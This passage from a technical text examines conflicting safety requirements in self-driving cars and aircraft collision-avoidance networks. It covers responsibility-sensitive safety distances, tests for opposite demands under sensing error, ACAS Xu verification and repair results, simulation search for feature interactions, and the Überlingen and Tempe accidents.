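or zero if this is negative. Here ρ is the rear car's reaction time, a is the most it might accelerate during that time, b is the braking it must then apply, and B is the hardest braking it expects from the front car, with b smaller than B. Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. With both cars at 20 metres per second, the required distance is then 34.1 metres.

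If the distance becomes too short, the rear car has to brake by at least b once its reaction time is over, until the distance is safe again. The rear car then never hits the front car, because the distance must stop being safe before any collision, and the formula makes the distance at that moment just large enough for the required response. *Slow Down, Move Over* contains a computer-checked proof of this part of RSS.

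A car can meet its duties to several others in the lane at once because those duties never conflict. A car that is too close to the vehicle ahead has to brake at a rate of at least b. Its only duty to the car behind is not to brake harder than B. Since b is smaller than B, any rate from b to B satisfies both. If several duties limit how much the car may accelerate, the strictest limit satisfies them all, so the car can consider each vehicle separately.

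Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this depends on the choice of duties. If the front car also had to speed up a little whenever another car approached fast from behind, it might have to accelerate for one car and brake for another at the same time. It would then have to consider all the vehicles together, which takes more computation and a different kind of proof. The highway proofs described earlier include such a duty, which is why their duties conflict for a car with one neighbour ahead and another behind.

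RSS also accounts for the failure in the braking example. If the follower reacts in one second without accelerating, brakes at 6 metres per second squared and assumes the car in front brakes at no more than 8, it should stay at least s − v²/16 metres behind, or 28.3 metres at 20 metres per second. The first car needs at least v²/16 metres to stop before the obstacle. Adding the two distances gives D + g ≥ s, which is the condition for keeping both properties. If both drivers keep these distances, the overlap of the two safe sets contains no unsafe states.

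But the follower was only 10 metres behind, and RSS does not prevent the collision in that case. The first car brakes for the obstacle and is hit by the follower, which is responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept this, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can do nothing to stop them from driving into it. They aim for a self-driving car that never causes an accident, even though it may still be in one. The car must take evasive action if another driver misbehaves, but only if it can do so without breaking its basic duties to everyone else, so in effect those duties take priority.

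A designer could go beyond RSS by having the car measure the gap behind it and leave more room in front whenever somebody is tailgating, so that the two gaps still add up to the follower's stopping distance. This would sometimes make the car slow down earlier but would never require it to speed up, so it should not conflict with the duties to vehicles ahead. However, the car would drive more slowly, and more drivers would probably cut in front of it.

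The guarantee also depends on the value of B. A car that hits a wall stops far more abruptly than one that brakes, so the car behind it may not be able to stop in time. Raising B covers more such cases but requires larger gaps. At the extreme, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, which increases the required distance in the example from 34.1 to 59.1 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that this would not allow a normal flow of traffic, and they want regulators to set the values.

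Hasuo describes RSS as a kind of contract, in which each car may assume that the others behave responsibly and must behave responsibly itself. The proof that a car is safe relies on that assumption about the others, so a separate proof has to show that the car's own responses follow the rules. For the single-lane case, Hasuo argues this only informally, because the five rules have no exact mathematical definition.

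On roads with several parallel lanes, two cars can collide only if they are too close both lengthwise and sideways. When they are, a car's duty concerns whichever distance became unsafe last. For example, if a car in the next lane drifts towards it, both cars must stop moving sideways towards each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no cars collide if every car does its duty, and say that a car's duties to different cars still do not contradict one another.

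This changes where routes with different shapes meet, such as at junctions and roundabouts. In one example from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a car has to continue straight along one route because of a car beside it and follow the curve of another route because of a second car, but it cannot do both. The original definitions therefore conflict at such places, so they adjust the definitions by measuring each car's sideways movement relative to its own route and accounting for which route has priority.

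## Checking for opposite demands in similar states

A search for conflicts in a single state finds nothing if two properties never apply in the same state. A controller may still be unable to satisfy both, because it acts on a measured state and often cannot change its output abruptly. In the earlier amber-light example, if the sensor has an error of half a metre, the controller cannot always determine whether the car is beyond 35 metres and must brake, or closer and must drive on.

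### A test for sensing error

Suppose every reading is within e of the true value. If two states s₁ and s₂ are at most 2e apart, the point halfway between them is within e of both, so either state can produce it as a reading. A controller that acts only on the reading then takes the same action in both states. If the first property permits no action in s₁ that the second permits in s₂, the controller breaks the first property in s₁, the second in s₂, or both. If the states are more than 2e apart, no reading can come from both.

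Regions with incompatible requirements must therefore be more than 2e apart. The amber-light rule needs a gap of more than one metre but has none. Choosing an action at random does not help, because every action is wrong in one of the two states.

With several sensors, the controller can tell two states apart if they differ by more than 2e in any one quantity, where each quantity has its own e. For some quantities, such as the controller's last action, e is zero because the controller can know them exactly.

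An engineer can run this test with the tools for single-state conflicts. The engineer first extends each precondition by e on every side to cover the readings its states can produce. The solver then searches for a reading at which the requirements are incompatible. This search also finds conflicts among three or more properties whose extended preconditions meet.

### A test for controllers that change gradually

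Even with perfect sensors, a controller may be unable to switch quickly enough from one action to another. Suppose that its output c changes by at most L per unit of state:

|c(s₁) − c(s₂)| ≤ L · |s₁ − s₂|

If the output has to be a₁ in s₁ and a₂ in s₂, it follows that

|s₁ − s₂| ≥ |a₁ − a₂| / L

For example, a car might be required to steer at −0.3 radians if an obstacle is on one side of its path and at +0.3 radians if it is on the other, a difference of 0.6 radians. If the controller's output changes by at most 0.2 radians for each metre the obstacle moves sideways, the two regions of obstacle positions must be at least 0.6/0.2 = 3 metres apart. Requiring steering angles of only ±0.2 radians would reduce this distance to 2 metres.

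Sensing error increases the necessary gap between the regions. If each reading can be off by up to e, two readings can be up to 2e closer together than the true states, so the regions have to be at least |a₁ − a₂|/L + 2e apart. In the example, this is 4 metres if e is half a metre.

Wang, Pei and colleagues (2018) note in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* that every neural network with a finite number of layers has some limit L on how fast its output can change as its input changes. L may be so large that the necessary gap between states with opposite requirements is tiny. But their verification method finishes sooner when L is small, so a designer who wants a network that is easy to verify may have to leave wider gaps.

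Even when the gap is wide enough, the controller can still behave badly inside it. A steering angle that changes continuously from −0.3 to +0.3 passes through zero, where the car drives straight ahead, possibly into the obstacle. If a third property forbids small steering angles throughout the gap, no continuous steering controller can satisfy all three properties, however wide the gap is.

### Robustness proofs that exclude each other

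The sensing-error test also applies to a common kind of proof about classifiers, networks that assign a label to each input. Katz and colleagues call a network δ-locally-robust at an input if it gives the same label to every input that differs by at most δ in each coordinate. These inputs form a box around the original one. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) treat the box as the precondition of a property that requires the correct label.

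If two inputs have different labels and differ by no more than 2δ in every coordinate, their boxes overlap, and an input in the overlap would need both labels. No network can be proved robust at both inputs unless the definition of robustness accepts a tie between the labels. Retraining cannot help, so the engineers have to reduce δ or check whether one of the labels is wrong.

Images usually pass this test easily. If δ is 0.03, two images are compatible if any pixel differs by more than 0.06. Bauer-Marquart and colleagues used this value to retrain a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They made it robust around ten images at once in all ten trials, and around 25 images at once in three of four trials.

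A similar limit applies to numerical outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a network as robust at an input if changing the input by at most ε changes the output by at most δ. If a network is robust at two inputs whose ε-regions overlap, its outputs at both are within δ of its output at a shared point. The two outputs can therefore differ by at most 2δ, so the network cannot meet a specification that requires a larger difference.

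### The collision-avoidance networks and their properties

The aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues verified provide a realistic set of properties to compare. The system, ACAS Xu, has 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation, called τ. The previous advice has five possible values: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The designers chose nine values of τ from 0 to 100 seconds.

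Each network receives the intruder's distance, bearing and relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. It gives each piece of advice a score, and the system issues the advice with the lowest score. Katz and colleagues published ten properties, with these input ranges:

| Property | Previous advice and τ | Distance (feet) | Bearing (radians, positive to the left) | Intruder's heading relative to own | Own speed; intruder's speed (feet per second) | Requirement |
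|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 55,948 or more | Any | Any | 1,145 or more; 60 or less | "Clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 |
| 2 | Any turn; any τ | 55,948 or more | Any | Any | 1,145 or more; 60 or less | "Clear of conflict" does not have the worst score |
| 3 | All except "clear of conflict" with τ of 60 or more | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | Opposite | 980 or more; 960 or more | Not "clear of conflict" |
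| 4 | As for property 3 | 1,500 to 1,800 | −0.06 to 0.06 | Same | 1,000 or more; 700 to 800 | Not "clear of conflict" |
| 5 | "Clear of conflict"; 0 | 250 to 400 | 0.2 to 0.4 | Opposite | 100 to 400; 0 to 400 | Strong right |
| 6 | "Clear of conflict"; 0 | 12,000 to 62,000 | At least 0.7 to either side | Opposite | 100 to 1,200; 0 to 1,200 | "Clear of conflict" |
| 7 | "Clear of conflict"; 100 | 0 to 60,760 | Any | Any | 100 to 1,200; 0 to 1,200 | No strong turn |
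| 8 | Weak left; 100 | 0 to 60,760 | −3.14 to −2.36 | About the same | 600 to 1,200; 600 to 1,200 | "Clear of conflict" or weak left |
| 9 | Weak right; 5 | 2,000 to 7,000 | −0.4 to −0.14 | Opposite | 100 to 150; 0 to 150 | Strong left |
| 10 | Strong left; 20 | 36,000 to 60,760 | 0.7 to 3.14 | Opposite | 900 to 1,200; 600 to 1,200 | "Clear of conflict" |

Two properties apply in the same state only if they concern the same network and their ranges overlap for all five inputs. Of the 45 pairs, only three meet this condition: property 1 with property 2, 6 or 7. A network that gives "clear of conflict" a score of zero and all other advice a higher score satisfies both properties in each of these pairs. No three properties apply in the same state, since properties 2, 6 and 7 concern different networks. The ten properties therefore do not conflict in any single state.

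Comparing the properties' five input ranges, ignoring which network applies, can reveal conflicts between similar states. Thirteen pairs of properties permit no advice in common. In eleven of them, the ranges are far apart in at least one input. For example, properties 5 and 9 require strong turns in opposite directions, but at distances that differ by at least 1,600 feet. The other two pairs are property 7 with property 5 and property 7 with property 9. Property 7 forbids the strong turns that properties 5 and 9 require, and its ranges contain theirs.

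Properties 7 and 9 cover states that differ in both τ and the previous advice. The previous advice is the system's own output, so sensing error cannot make a state covered by one property look like a state covered by the other.

### Properties 5 and 7

Properties 5 and 7 have the same previous advice and differ only in τ, which is 0 seconds for one and 100 for the other. The system could confuse them under the sensing-error test only if τ were wrong by at least 50 seconds, which seems unlikely.

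But no instrument measures τ directly. Taken literally, it is the vertical distance left before the aircraft lose separation, divided by the speed at which they are closing it. If an intruder is 10 feet outside the limit and closing at a tenth of a foot per second, τ is 100 seconds and property 7 forbids a strong turn. If the intruder were 10 feet closer in altitude, separation would already be lost, so τ would be 0 and property 5 could require a strong right turn. An error of 5 feet in the measured vertical distance is enough to confuse the two situations.

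So these properties conflict between similar states, unless the system calculates τ in a way that prevents such jumps. The problem is easy to miss in the verbal description of property 7, which refers to a large vertical separation, while the formal version only requires τ to be 100. The designers could limit property 7 to intruders that are actually far above or below, but the networks do not receive the vertical distance as an input.

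Wang and colleagues added five more properties, including property 11, which is compatible with property 7 although its description suggests a conflict. They describe it as a preference for "strong right" over "clear of conflict" when the intruder is near and on the left but the vertical separation is comparatively large. The formal version, however, has the same network and input ranges as property 5, with τ at 0. It requires only that "strong right" score lower than "clear of conflict", which follows from property 5. Even if property 11 applied at a τ of 100, a network could satisfy both it and property 7 by scoring "weak right" lowest and "strong right" second.

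The published ranges also differ between papers. Wang and colleagues give the bearing in property 9 as 0.7 to 3.14 radians instead of −0.4 to −0.14. The range they give belongs to property 10, so this is probably a copying error, but it puts the intruder on the wrong side of the aircraft. Anyone comparing properties should use the ranges in the verifier's input files.

### Opposite turns from the same network

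Properties 14 and 15 of Wang and colleagues are a clearer case of opposite demands. They concern the same two networks, with τ at 0 and a strong turn as the previous advice. When the intruder is 250 to 400 feet away, the advice must be "strong right" if the intruder's bearing is 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the left, and "strong left" if it is 0.2 to 0.4 radians to the right.

The two regions are 0.4 radians apart, so a bearing error of 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees) can make them indistinguishable. At 250 feet, the nearest intruder positions in the two regions are about 99 feet apart, so a position error of 50 feet has the same effect. With more accurate sensors, the properties are compatible because the system selects advice from a list and can switch abruptly from one turn to the other.

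A network can make this switch within a very small change of bearing. Wang and colleagues examined the network for a τ of 1 second and a previous advice of "clear of conflict", with an intruder 400 feet away on the opposite heading. For bearings between 0.0085 and 0.1 radians to the left, the network always advised "strong right". Between 0.0085 radians to the left and 0.1 radians to the right, it gave different advice almost everywhere. An error of half a degree in the bearing can therefore change the advice for an intruder straight ahead. This is harmless if either turn avoids the collision, but Katz and colleagues left it to future work to verify that following the advice avoids collisions.

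Comparing these properties requires only arithmetic on the input ranges. But a verifier has to analyse two networks together to check how much the advice changes between networks for neighbouring values of τ. The standard query language has allowed this only since 2026.

### What later verification found

The solver that Katz and colleagues used timed out on property 7, but later tools found that the network violates it. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) reports counterexamples to properties 7 and 8. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *UR4NNV*, confirm both violations with two exact verification methods, one of which took about 80 minutes on property 7.

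The violation of property 7 is a bug, not evidence of a conflict. None of the other nine properties requires a strong turn from that network, so a better network could satisfy every property that applies to it. The possible confusion with property 5 is a separate problem and would remain even after a perfect repair.

The original solver ran out of time on property 1 for four networks, but *Fast Falsification* reports that another verifier proved all 45 networks safe for that property. The paper also reports that three networks violate properties 3 and 4. Katz and colleagues had proved both properties for the other 42 networks, so these three must be the ones that the properties' definitions exempt. In those networks τ is at least 60 seconds, and flying on may be reasonable.

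Later papers report that 34 or 35 networks violate property 2. Wang and colleagues attribute two of the original counterexamples to rounding errors. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) reports that on one network, at least 2.35% of the inputs that the property covers violate it, so not all the violations are isolated points.

### Buffers and memory

Designers can prevent opposite demands by leaving a buffer between the two preconditions, where either action is acceptable. Suppose a car approaches the amber light at 50 kilometres an hour, can brake at 3 metres per second squared, and has 3 seconds before the light turns red. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop from any distance above 32.2 metres and can reach the line in time from any distance below 41.7 metres. The designers can therefore require braking only beyond 41.7 metres and driving on only within 32.2 metres. This leaves a buffer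 of 9.5 metres, far more than the one metre the sensor needs.

A buffer is possible only if the system has an acceptable action everywhere in it. At 72 kilometres an hour, the car needs 66.7 metres to stop but covers only 60 metres before the light turns red. If it is between 60 and 66.7 metres from the light, it can neither stop in time nor reach the light before it turns red, so it has to approach traffic lights more slowly.

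Inside the buffer, the car still has to choose one action and complete it. If its braking force rises gradually across the buffer, the car brakes at about half strength 37 metres from the line. If it keeps braking at that rate, it reaches the line after 3.2 seconds, just after the light turns red. A controller that scores "brake" and "drive on" separately and picks the better one avoids such compromises.

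Near the point where the scores are equal, however, small errors could make the car alternate between the two actions. A controller that remembers its last action can prevent this by keeping its first choice while the car is in the buffer. But memory does not help when a property requires a particular action regardless of history. Properties 14 and 15 apply whether the previous advice was "strong left" or "strong right", so the aircraft can safely keep its earlier choice only in the 0.4 radians between the ranges the two properties cover.

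Memory can also cause violations, as the aircraft networks' bias towards repeating their previous advice did with property 2.

### Repairing a network for several properties

If the properties are compatible but the network violates some of them, the designers can repair it. Some repair methods target one property at a time. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) repairs property 2 in 34 of the aircraft networks and compares each repaired network with the original on more than 24 million inputs. Close agreement makes it less likely, though not impossible, that the repair has broken another property.

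The method of Bauer-Marquart and colleagues can handle several properties together. It searches for inputs that violate each property and retrains the network with a penalty for each violation, doubling the penalty if the violation persists. A verifier then checks the result. The method succeeded in 28 of 36 cases, and the repaired networks typically matched the originals on 99.5% of test inputs.

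All 28 successes were for property 2 alone. The verifier could not reach a verdict on property 7, and the repair for property 8 ran out of time. The only attempt to repair several properties together, which covered properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 on one network, also ran out of time. The ranges in the table show that these five are compatible. Only properties 1 and 2 apply together, and property 8 is far from each of the others in either bearing or the intruder's speed. The failure was therefore due to the method or its three-hour limit, not to a conflict.

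*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) also defines repair for a whole set of properties. Where a sample input violates a property, the method retrains the network to imitate the closest outputs it gives for acceptable samples. This took less than three minutes for each of the networks that violate properties 7 and 8. Afterwards every test sample was correct, though this does not prove that the repaired networks satisfy the properties for all inputs.

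Another approach is to correct the network's scores while it runs. *Self-Correcting Neural Networks For Safe Classification* (2021) does this for nine of the ten properties by treating them as rules that certain advice must score lower than other advice. The excluded property is presumably property 1, which limits the value of a score.

Repairs and corrections of this kind apply to the network's input, which may differ from the true state. To allow for sensing error, engineers have to extend each precondition before they repair or verify the network. For example, if the measured bearing can be wrong by 0.05 radians, the network has to output "strong right" for every measured bearing from 0.15 to 0.45 radians to guarantee property 5 for true bearings from 0.2 to 0.4. The other inputs need similar margins.

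## Searching for conflicts in simulation, and what accidents have shown

The checks described so far need properties written as formulas and a model that a solver or similar program can analyse. Engineers often have neither for a complete car. The networks that interpret the camera images may be too large to verify, and suppliers may not reveal how their software works. But engineers usually have a simulator, so they can test the whole car in many traffic situations and look for those in which its safety functions conflict.

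### Functions that work only on their own

Engineers often build driving software from separate functions called features, such as emergency braking and lane keeping. A feature interaction occurs when one feature affects the behaviour of another. Some interactions are intended, but others lead to accidents even though each feature works correctly on its own.

Suppose a car is driving at 20 metres per second round a bend with a radius of 60 metres, and its tyres can provide a total acceleration of at most 8 metres per second squared. Lane keeping needs 20²/60, or about 6.7, to follow the bend. When an obstacle appears, emergency braking commands a deceleration of 6. The two accelerations are at right angles, so together they require √(6.7² + 6²), or about 9, and the car slides. The tyres could have provided either acceleration alone. A team that only looked for contradictory commands to the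 same device would miss this interaction, because one feature controls the brakes and the other the steering.

Features are especially likely to interact when they share a device. *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search* (Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a cruise control that keeps the car at the speed of the vehicle ahead and so overrides an emergency stop command.

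### When simulation is the only option

If a solver can handle the model, it is the better choice. But *A Survey on Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving Systems in High-Fidelity Simulation* (Zhong, Tang and colleagues, 2021) found that nobody had proposed a way to verify a complete driving system, partly because its perception relies on several neural networks that are hard to verify even one at a time.

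Driving on real roads tests the whole system, but too slowly. Zhong and colleagues cite an estimate that a self-driving car would have to drive more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence, that it is 20% safer than a human driver. Some situations, such as a pedestrian stepping out just in front of the car, are also too dangerous to stage.

Simulation is sometimes necessary even when a model is available. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had executable models of every feature they tested, but the models used continuous numerical calculations that verification tools generally cannot handle. They also wanted to find interactions among any number of features, but most of the verification methods they reviewed compared features in pairs.

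### A search guided by near misses

The test system, SafeDrive, came from the company IEE and had four features: cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection, and emergency braking for other obstacles. All four can brake and accelerate, and cruise control and sign recognition can also steer. An integration component receives commands from all four and selects which ones reach the brakes, throttle and steering.

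Rules for deciding which feature takes priority are hard to get right. Suppose the car ahead speeds up to get through a traffic light before it turns red. Cruise control accelerates to follow that car, while sign recognition brakes for the light. The engineers could give priority to sign recognition whenever the car can stop safely, but whether it can depends on the speed, the road, the weather and the distance to the car behind.

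Nine values define each simulated test:

- the pedestrian's starting position (two values), direction and speed
- the speeds of the self-driving car and the car ahead
- the starting position of the car ahead
- the position of a stop sign or speed-limit sign
- the density of the fog, on a ten-step scale

Most random choices of these values would probably produce uneventful drives, so the researchers score each test by how close it comes to a failure. The car has five safety requirements: avoid hitting pedestrians, avoid hitting other cars, stop at stop signs, obey speed limits and keep a safe distance. One feature is responsible for each requirement. Each test gets a score from 0 to 3 for every combination of a requirement and a branch in the integration component's program.

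| Score | What happened in the simulation |
|---|---|
| Above 2 | The integration component did not use this branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It used the branch, but did not replace a command from the responsible feature with a less safe one, such as weaker braking |
| Above 0, up to 1 | It did replace such a command, but the car did not violate the requirement |
| 0 | The car violated the requirement |

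Within each range, a lower score means the test came closer to the next stage. For example, once the integration component has weakened a braking command from pedestrian protection, the score falls as the car gets closer to the pedestrian.

The search starts by simulating a varied set of random tests. It then mixes pairs of promising tests and slightly changes some of their values, as in biological evolution. If a new test makes no sense, such as one where the "car ahead" would start behind, the program picks new values. For each combination that has not yet reached zero, it keeps the test with the lowest score, then repeats the process. It stops after 12 hours or when every score has reached zero.

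Finally, the researchers rerun each test that violated a requirement, using only the feature responsible for that requirement. They count the violation as a feature interaction failure only if that feature alone prevents it.

IEE's engineers had written two versions of the integration component to handle the interactions they knew about. The researchers ran the search 20 times on each version and compared it with two simpler searches that used only part of the score.

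| What guided the search | Average failures found, version 1 | Average failures found, version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, less safe commands and violations | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Branches and violations | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Branches only | 0.4 | 1.8 |

All three searches executed every branch of the integration component in every run. A test report that gives only code coverage, as many do, would therefore have shown 100% for a search that found almost nothing.

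The researchers showed IEE's engineers four of the failures, chosen at random. The engineers had not known about any of them, and found ways to avoid all four by changing the integration component. This suggests that the four were faults in the priority rules rather than states in which every action violates some requirement. *Automated Repair of Feature Interaction Failures in Automated Driving Systems* is about correcting such faults automatically. To check whether a failure is a true conflict, engineers could restart the simulation shortly before the violation and try other combinations of braking and steering. If one of them satisfies every requirement, the failure is a bug.

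### Several self-driving cars at once

Simulators usually surround the car under test with pre-programmed vehicles that hardly react to it. This hides failures that occur only when several self-driving cars respond to one another. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a self-driving car avoids a pre-programmed vehicle, but the two collide when both drive themselves between the same starting points and destinations.

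The researchers' program, EVITA, varies the number of cars, their starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of the traffic lights. It counts an interaction whenever a car changes its planned path, probably because of another car, a traffic light or a road sign. The search favours scenarios with many interactions, with kinds of interaction that earlier scenarios lacked, and with few cars, which makes any failure easier to understand. The program counts collisions separately, and they do not affect the search.

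Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier program that searches directly for collisions and traffic violations. They tested both on Baidu Apollo, an industrial driving system, in a simulated street block in Sunnyvale, California. The programs produced similar numbers of interactions, but EVITA found more collisions and more types of collision. A collision's type depends on which part of the car was hit and on the relative speed and angle.

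| Result on Baidu Apollo | EVITA | DoppelTest |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 53 | 30 |
| Types of collision | 14 | 4 |

In tests with FrenetiX, an open-source program for planning a car's path, EVITA also found more types of collision on all five highway and suburban maps. Cavaleri and colleagues argue that a search aimed directly at violations tends to find the same ones repeatedly.

Many of these 53 collisions may be ordinary planning errors rather than conflicts. EVITA excludes some unavoidable collisions by rejecting scenarios in which two cars start too close together in the same lane. But it does not check whether another manoeuvre could have prevented the remaining collisions. That would require working out the states from which all the cars can stay safe, as in the air taxi example.

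Incompatible decisions can also leave cars stuck. In *COSAFE*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe two self-driving cars at a junction without traffic lights. If a separate safety system takes over each car to prevent a collision, each may wait indefinitely for the other.

### Why finding nothing proves little

A search in simulation can find a conflict but cannot prove that none exists. If each simulation takes three minutes, a 12-hour search can run 240. Trying every combination of just ten values for each of SafeDrive's nine inputs would take a billion simulations, or about 5,700 years, and could still miss a failure that lies between those values.

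Waiting until the search stops finding new failures does not help much either. In the SafeDrive experiments, the results levelled off after about ten hours, with some scores still above zero. The researchers could not tell whether the missing failures were impossible or the search had not found them. In version 1, the best search found about six failures, while the search guided only by branches found 0.4 on average, so more than half of its runs must have found none. A team that used only the weaker search could easily have concluded that the features worked well together.

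A simulation also cannot reveal a conflict that involves something it leaves out. The SafeDrive tests contained one car ahead, one pedestrian and one sign, but no car behind. However long the search ran, it could not have found the conflict described earlier between stopping for an obstacle and braking gently enough for a car following closely.

### Überlingen, 2002: climb or descend

Accident investigations show how conflicts arise in systems already in use. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger aircraft and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both had been flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes. Both carried TCAS, a system that detects nearby aircraft and advises the crew to climb or descend when a collision threatens. The systems on two aircraft coordinate their initial advice so that one crew is told to climb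 and the other to descend.

Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller instructs the Tupolev to descend |
| 38 | The Tupolev's crew starts to descend |
| 36 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend, and the Boeing's crew follows the advice |
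| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent by radio, but the controller does not notice |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

For more than half a minute, the Tupolev's crew could not obey both the controller and TCAS. If "follow the controller's instruction" and "follow the TCAS advice" are both strict rules, they conflict in a single state, because the first permits only descending and the second only climbing. The BFU's investigation supports this reading, since it listed incomplete and partly contradictory TCAS rules among the causes.

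| Document | What it said |
|---|---|
| International flight procedures | TCAS assists pilots, who keep full authority over how to resolve a traffic conflict |
| International technical standards (Annex 10) | Pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to the advice |
| TCAS manufacturer's guide | Pilots must follow the advice even against a controller's instruction, except in an emergency, but TCAS is a backup to air traffic control |
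| Tupolev flight manual | Looking out and carrying out all the controller's instructions are the most important means of avoiding collisions, and TCAS is an additional instrument |
| European guidance on pilot training | If the two disagree, pilots should follow TCAS |

The last document resolved the conflict correctly, but it was not legally binding for either aircraft because the countries responsible for them did not belong to the organization that issued it.

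The crew noticed the contradiction. The cockpit transcript published with the BFU's report includes the remark that the controller "is guiding us down", and the copilot questioned the descent twice. Russia argued in a dissenting statement that the crew could not follow the advice to climb. By then the aircraft had descended to 35,500 feet, and the controller had reported other traffic above it at 36,000 feet, but the Boeing had already left that height.

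The instructions conflicted, but the collision could still have been avoided. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, showed that the aircraft would have passed each other safely if both crews had followed the initial TCAS advice accurately. The controller's instruction alone would probably have worked too. If the Boeing had stayed at 36,000 feet, the Tupolev would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. Although the BFU found that the instruction came too late to ensure the required separation throughout, that gap would have been enough to avoid a collision. The accident was therefore a feature interaction of the kind that Ben Abdessalem and colleagues looked for, in which each safety function alone prevents the accident but the combination causes it.

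Whether the two functions conflicted depended on a height difference of only about 50 feet between the aircraft. TCAS instructed the Boeing to descend because it was slightly lower. If the Tupolev had been lower, TCAS would presumably have instructed it to descend, as the controller had. When two aircraft are at almost the same height and neither has started to climb or descend, a controller who picks one to descend will therefore contradict TCAS about half the time.

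TCAS could reverse its advice during an encounter only under certain conditions, including that the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at similar rates, which is presumably why TCAS did not reverse its advice. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have reversed the advice, and that the Boeing could then have avoided the collision.

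An analyst could have found the conflict with a simple check, by listing the duties of pilots and controllers together and asking whether an instruction to descend and advice to climb could apply at the same time. But the rules were scattered, and the clearest ban on manoeuvring against TCAS was in Annex 10, which contains mainly technical specifications.

A check that included timing would have revealed another gap. International rules barred controllers from changing an aircraft's flight path once its pilot had reported following TCAS advice. Before that report, a controller could give a contrary instruction without breaking that rule. The Boeing's crew reported its descent 23 seconds after the advice. The controller, who was working alone at two workstations, was dealing with a third aircraft on another frequency.

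The conflict was one of several causes. The controller noticed too late that the aircraft would come dangerously close, partly because a colleague had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. A visual collision warning and the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres were also off because of maintenance work. If the controller had kept the aircraft far enough apart, TCAS would not have issued any advice.

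In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow TCAS advice unless doing so is too dangerous, even if a controller gives a contrary instruction before, during or after the advice. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS priority in November 2003. In its final report in May 2004, the BFU still called for uniform and unambiguous rules in all the relevant documents. It also recommended developing a way to send TCAS advice to controllers automatically, so that they would know about it before the pilot reported it.

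### Tempe, 2018: one braking system switched off

Another way to deal with an interaction between features is to disable one of them. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test vehicle struck and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had built the vehicle by adding its own driving system to a Volvo, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

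The Volvo came with automatic braking to help a human driver. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber disabled this feature because it was not compatible with Uber's own driving system at the time. This prevented the two systems from interfering with each other, but left only Uber's system and the human operator to prevent a collision.

On the published evidence, the crash itself was the result of a bug in Uber's system rather than a conflict, by the test used earlier to tell the two apart. The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB findings quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News' *Plenty of blame for pedestrian fatality involving experimental autonomous vehicle*. At the road's speed limit of 45 miles per hour, a car covers about 113 metres in 5.6 seconds, and needs only about 34 metres to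 stop if it brakes at 6 metres per second squared. The car could therefore have braked in time, and nothing in the published findings suggests that another safety property forbade it.

The decision to disable the Volvo's braking still needed its own check. Before switching off a feature, engineers can simulate the same situations with it on and off, and look for accidents that only that feature would have prevented. If they find any, something or someone else has to prevent those accidents. In the test vehicle, that was ultimately the operator, who was looking at a mobile device. Less than five months earlier, Uber had reduced the number of operators per vehicle from two to one.

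Uber extensively changed its driving system after the crash (Fortune, 2019). The company told the NTSB that the new software would have correctly identified the woman and started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

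## Whether these conflicts are ethical dilemmas

When engineers cannot remove a conflict, they have to compromise one of the properties. If the properties protect different people, choosing between them looks like an ethical decision. Writers on self-driving cars often compare this choice to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Some conflicts between properties resemble this, but most do not, and the best-known surveys on the subject are mainly about a different kind of dilemma.

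### What people approve of and what they would buy

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys with a total of 1,928 participants. The participants all lived in the United States and each received 25 cents through Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, so they were not necessarily representative of the country.

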